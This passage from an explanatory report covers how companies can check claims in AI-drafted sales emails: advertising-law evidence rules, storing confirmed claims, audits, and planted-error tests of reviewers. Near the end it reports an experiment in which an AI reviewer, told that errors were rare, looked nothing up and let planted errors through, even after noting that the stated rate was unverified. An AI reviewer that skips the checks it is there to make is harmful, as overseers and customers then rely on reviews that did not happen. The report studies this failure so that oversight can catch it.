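| Messages covered | Marketing emails, mailings, brochures, follow-up literature and companies' own websites, among others | Advertising claims, "however conveyed" |
| Messages left out | Phone calls and private correspondence, including letters to customers about existing relationships or past purchases | The policy lists no exempt messages |
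| Evidence required | Documents | A reasonable basis, which varies with the claim |
| Legal force | None of its own, though the ASA system can refer offenders to enforcement authorities | Breaking the rule violates federal law |

It is unclear whether the UK code covers the hospital email. The Committee of Advertising Practice's *The CAP Code* excludes correspondence about existing relationships, which describes a renewal reminder, but the line about other customers' savings reads more like marketing. The code would almost certainly apply if the seller put the same line in a first email to a hospital that had never bought anything. It wouldn't matter that the recipient is a business, because the code defines a consumer as anyone likely to see the message, "whether in the course of business or not".

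US law can also protect business buyers. According to an article on Mondaq, the relevant section of the FTC Act doesn't limit "consumers" to individuals. The law firm Venable (2020) cites a 2008 case, *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.*, in which a federal court in Illinois counted businesses as consumers. The FTC is still unlikely to pursue one sales email. It tells small businesses that it concentrates on national advertising and patterns of deception, and leaves most individual disputes to others. But when an AI system puts the same invented figure into hundreds of emails, it starts to look like a pattern. It would be simpler for a company to keep evidence for every claim of this kind than to work out which emails the rules cover.

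Claim D, the 40% saving, is such a claim. It is about the product's performance, one of the subjects for which FTC's *Advertising and Marketing on the Internet* especially stresses evidence. The seller can't supply that evidence from memory, even if she is right. FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable evidence" that the company has when it makes the claim. For D, that would mean data from customers who measured their review time.

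A colleague's assurance isn't enough either, so the record should link to the study itself. The FTC's guide for online advertisers warns advertising agencies that they may not simply rely on a client's word that evidence exists. The warning is for agencies, but a sales team whose record reads "marketing confirmed the figure" is also relying on someone's word.

The record should also preserve the exact wording, because small edits can change how much evidence the company needs. If the drafting model rewrites D as "Studies show that customers cut their review time by 40%", the company has to have studies. The FTC also requires companies to support what their claims reasonably imply. A hospital buyer may take "similar customers" to mean other hospitals, and a study of law firms wouldn't support that reading.

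A company still needs evidence if it replaces the figure with a quotation from a happy customer. In the UK, it must hold documentary evidence that the testimonial is genuine and contact details for the person who gave it. In the US, a company can't use a testimonial to make a claim that it couldn't substantiate itself.

Claim C, about the new records system, doesn't need such evidence because it describes the hospital's own plans. The seller can reasonably confirm it from the conversation at lunch, and recording who told her and when is enough.

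### A confirmed claim as a stored entry

Unless the software adds the seller's answer about C to the system's data, the checker will flag the claim again next week. The invented entries below show what to store for C, and for D after marketing has found a study with a lower figure.

| Field | C: new records system | D: review time, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The hospital plans to change its records system in May | Hospitals in our study cut their review time by 25% on average |
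| Confirmed by | The seller | A marketing analyst and a second colleague |
| Basis | The buyer told her over lunch on 3 March | A study of 30 hospitals, with a link to the file |
| Date confirmed | 5 March | 6 March |
| Use in | Emails to this hospital | Emails to any hospital |
| Expires | 30 April | At the next major change to the product |

When the AI next drafts an email to the hospital, the checker will find the entry for C. It should label the claim "reported by the seller, 3 March" instead of "supported", because there is still no document that supports it. A colleague covering her inbox can then use the claim even though he wasn't at the lunch, and he knows whom to ask if something seems wrong.

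The entry names the customer because another hospital may have different plans, and because this hospital may not want its plans mentioned to anyone else.

The entry expires before the project starts because the phrase "when you change your records system in May" will be wrong by June, even if everything goes to plan. If the buyer postpones the project to September, the seller should replace the entry at once. The software can keep the old version with an end date, so that nobody later thinks the March email contained a careless error.

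A correction may require fixing the source of the error. When the seller changes "24-hour support" to business hours (claim B), the price sheet is already right and the system needs no new fact. The error may have come from something else, such as an old brochure in the drafting model's folder, which somebody should find and remove. If a reviewer discovers that the security certificate (claim E) has lapsed, somebody should correct the internal page as well as the email, or the next draft will repeat the error.

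The record should also include the reason for a deletion. If the seller cuts D because no evidence has arrived, the record should say "no evidence yet". Recording D as "false" would repeat the closed-world mistake, and the checker might later contradict a figure that marketing had already measured.

### How a mistaken confirmation spreads

A stored confirmation can make a mistake harder to catch. Suppose the seller half-remembers the 40% figure from an earlier AI draft and clicks "I know this". If the software stores her answer as a fact, the drafting model will use the figure in new emails, and the checker will mark it as supported by her entry, even though she got it from the AI.

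The same loop can form without any store of confirmed claims. The system's data include past messages, so once the seller sends the hospital email, a checker can find the 40% figure in her sent folder. A checker should therefore not accept the company's own outgoing messages as evidence for a claim, because they show only that somebody has made it before.

A wrongly confirmed claim does more damage the more often it is reused. The reviewer with the imperfect memory in the earlier example confirmed 60 claims, 15 of them false. If the software stored all 60 and used each in ten later emails, 150 emails would contain an unflagged false claim. If the software didn't store them, the checker would flag the claims each time, and a reviewer would have another chance to notice the errors.

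The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns of the same danger in AI systems that make decisions about people. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, notes that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise". It recommends logging what the reviewer considered in each decision, and having a way to review decisions again if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer".

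The basis for a stored claim should be visible wherever the claim is used. The next reader can judge the claim from a note such as "The buyer told me on 3 March", but not from a green tick. The software should also list the emails that used each claim, so that the team can find the customers who received it if it turns out to be false.

A second person should approve any claim that will go to many customers. Suppose the second person is as accurate as the first and judges independently, approving 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Of the 45 true and 15 false claims that the first reviewer confirmed, the second would approve about 40 true and four or five false ones. The share of false claims would fall from 25% to 10%, though a few more true claims would be rejected. Nothing improves if the second person simply trusts the first, so he should see the study behind the claim before his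 colleague's verdict.

This safeguard makes little sense for C, since nobody else on the team was at the lunch. Limiting C's entry to one customer and a few weeks helps more. An entry used in five emails a week can reach 260 recipients in a year, but only 40 if it expires after eight weeks. Price entries can expire when a new price sheet comes out, and certificate entries on the date printed on the certificate. When an entry expires, the checker should ask for a new confirmation instead of renewing the old one.

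### Recorded reasons at Anthropic

When Albert, who works on Anthropic's sales team, edits or rejects one of Claude's proposed updates to the customer database, Claude records the reason so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Albert advises other teams to have Claude write the reason into the skill when they correct a draft or dismiss a suggested opening for a sales message.

When Claude flags a possibly stale entry in the team's knowledge base, users check it. Once one person has checked a product fact there, colleagues don't each have to check it in their own emails. This relies on Claude noticing that the information may have changed, so entries with a known end date, such as certificates, should still carry an expiry date.

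A reason written into general instructions can be applied to cases it doesn't fit. If the seller corrects the hospital's support hours and Claude records "our support runs during business hours only", later drafts will be wrong for customers who have paid for more. The reason should include its scope, as in "this hospital's plan includes business-hours support only".

Albert's team moves a skill into a shared collection once its representatives use it consistently in their daily work. Regular use shows that people find a skill helpful, but a popular skill can still contain a wrong instruction. Albert gives no figures on how often Claude repeated mistakes before and after it began recording reasons. He describes recorded reasons for edits and rejections, but not for approvals. For claims that go to customers, the reasons for approvals matter at least as much, because a mistake reaches the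 customer when a reviewer approves it.

### Why a high confirmation rate proves little

If the records show that reviewers confirm 90% of flagged claims, the checker may be raising many false alarms that the reviewers recognise, or the reviewers may be clicking "I know this" to clear the screen. The two invented teams below both have a 90% confirmation rate.

| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
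| Flagged claims | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged claims that are true | 90 | 50 |
| True claims confirmed | 90 | 45 |
| False claims confirmed | 0 | 45 |
| Confirmation rate | 90% | 90% |

An ICO case study on hiring shows that a recorded human decision can involve almost no review. A recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats those rejections as decisions made solely by the software.

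Recording how long a reviewer takes can help, but only for some claims. The seller can honestly confirm C in a second. Nobody can read a study that fast, so a one-second confirmation of D is suspicious, especially if the log shows that she never opened the file.

To find out whether confirmed claims are true, an auditor has to check a random sample of them. The auditor shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, and should be free to ask customers or colleagues when the files don't settle a claim. Some claims will stay unsettled, and the auditor should count those separately instead of assuming they are true. If 6 of 60 audited claims turn out to be false, the share of all confirmed claims that are false is probably between 5% and 20%.

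The sample should also include deleted claims. Otherwise, a reviewer who deletes every flagged sentence would have a perfect record, even if some of those sentences were true and useful to customers.

An audit of confirmed claims shows how many false ones went out, but not what share of the false claims the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. A company can measure that share by planting errors itself.

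### Planted errors, and how airports use them

Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software adds fictional guns or explosives to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and the screener has to spot them. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, Transportation Security Administration screeners who miss too many of these images in a month have to take remedial training, though the pass mark is confidential.

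The audit found that some airports' results were missing in every year from 2009 to 2014, because software was incompatible and results weren't uploaded automatically. The TSA also hadn't analysed the national results for trends. When it did in 2017, it concluded that the images were an "effective vigilance tool" but a poor guide to designing training, because they appeared at random. That is the agency's own judgement, and the GAO withheld the detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the test improved screening.

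In a separate programme, role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The TSA decided in 2015 that earlier pass rates were unreliable and probably too high, and it hired a contractor to validate the tests independently. A sales manager whose performance depends on the results of such tests shouldn't be the only person who runs them.

The ICO's audit toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to make sure that human review is meaningful. In an email tool, the test could include four kinds of planted claim:

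- **A false claim with a "contradicted" flag**, such as the wrong support hours, to see whether reviewers use the source.
- **A false claim with a "not found" flag**, such as an invented saving, to see whether they ask for evidence.
- **A false claim without a flag**, such as a wrong renewal date, to see whether they read the rest of the email.
- **A true claim with a "not found" flag** that the reviewer knows to be true, to see whether they delete good sentences.

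The software must stop every planted false claim from leaving the company. Unlike a planted weapon on an X-ray image, which harms nobody if the screener misses it, a planted price in an email could bind the company or mislead a customer. If the reviewer tries to send the message, the software should stop it, reveal the test and restore the correct text. It must also keep the planted claim out of the store of confirmed facts and the archive of past messages. If reviewers can copy a draft into another program, live tests are too risky, and practice drafts for invented customers are safer.

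Reviewers should know that some drafts contain tests, but not which ones. Otherwise the first test they fail will feel like a trap, and they may spend more effort spotting planted claims than checking claims.

### What 26 out of 40 means

Suppose a team reviews 200 drafts a day and the company plants a false claim in 2% of them. After ten working days, the team has reviewed 40 planted claims. If reviewers caught 26 of them, the detection rate was 65%.

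With only 40 results, chance plays a large part. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ results, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.65$ and $n = 40$, the interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from about 22% to 50% of the errors.

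If the team redesigned its flags and then caught 30 of another 40 planted errors, its catch rate would rise from 65% to 75%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 350 planted errors to measure a rate near 65% to within five percentage points.

The results are even less informative about individual reviewers. If eight reviewers each saw five planted errors, the interval for the catch rate of one who caught three would run from 23% to 88%, so a ranking of the reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

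The formula also treats the 40 results as independent, but several come from the same reviewer. In Lijo's simulation of 16 workers with 15 tasks each, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time when the calculation ignored who had done which task.

The choice of planted errors also affects the rate at which reviewers catch them. An obviously absurd price would make reviewers look better than they are, so the planted errors should resemble real mistakes from past audits, in roughly the same proportions. Frequent tests may also keep reviewers more alert than they would be if errors were rare. The extra alertness would improve the emails, but the measured rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

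### AI reviewers who were told that errors were rare

Lijo's experiment, which tested only AI reviewers, shows that detection can depend closely on how many facts a reviewer looks up.

The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. A lookup tool showed the reviewer one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs for each number tested.

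| Lookups per brief | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup helped most, catching eight of the 25 errors, about twice as many as checking a random line would have. Two more lookups caught only four more. With 25 briefs at each level, the middle two rates are imprecise, but the rise from none to all is clear.

In another part, the reviewer chose how much to check after Lijo told it how often the drafter made mistakes. According to the instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. The reviewer followed this arithmetic almost exactly. When the true rate was 2%, three quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 10% and above, every review covered all nine lines.

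An understated error rate easily misled the AI reviewer. When 30% of the briefs were faulty but the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. By the time estimates in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

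The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. A log of lookups would have revealed the problem before any customer complained. People can check a claim and still misjudge it, as some users of the U-Lens display did, so a log of opened sources can show that a human reviewer didn't check, but not that they checked well.

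The study used one model, whose instructions stated the costs, so people may respond differently when told that the error rate is low. It still gives managers a reason to be careful about announcing that "only 3% of claims are wrong", particularly if that figure comes from approvals nobody has audited.

The records may eventually show that some messages need less review. Lijo calculates that a company needs about $3/q^\dagger$ audited drafts, all free of errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than $q^\dagger$, the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. For the 0.85% threshold in his example, that is 352 drafts. If the audit found one error, the company would need roughly 560. The drafts have to be of the same kind, so error-free replies about opening hours can't justify sending renewal offers unread. The company should restart the count when it changes its drafting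 model.
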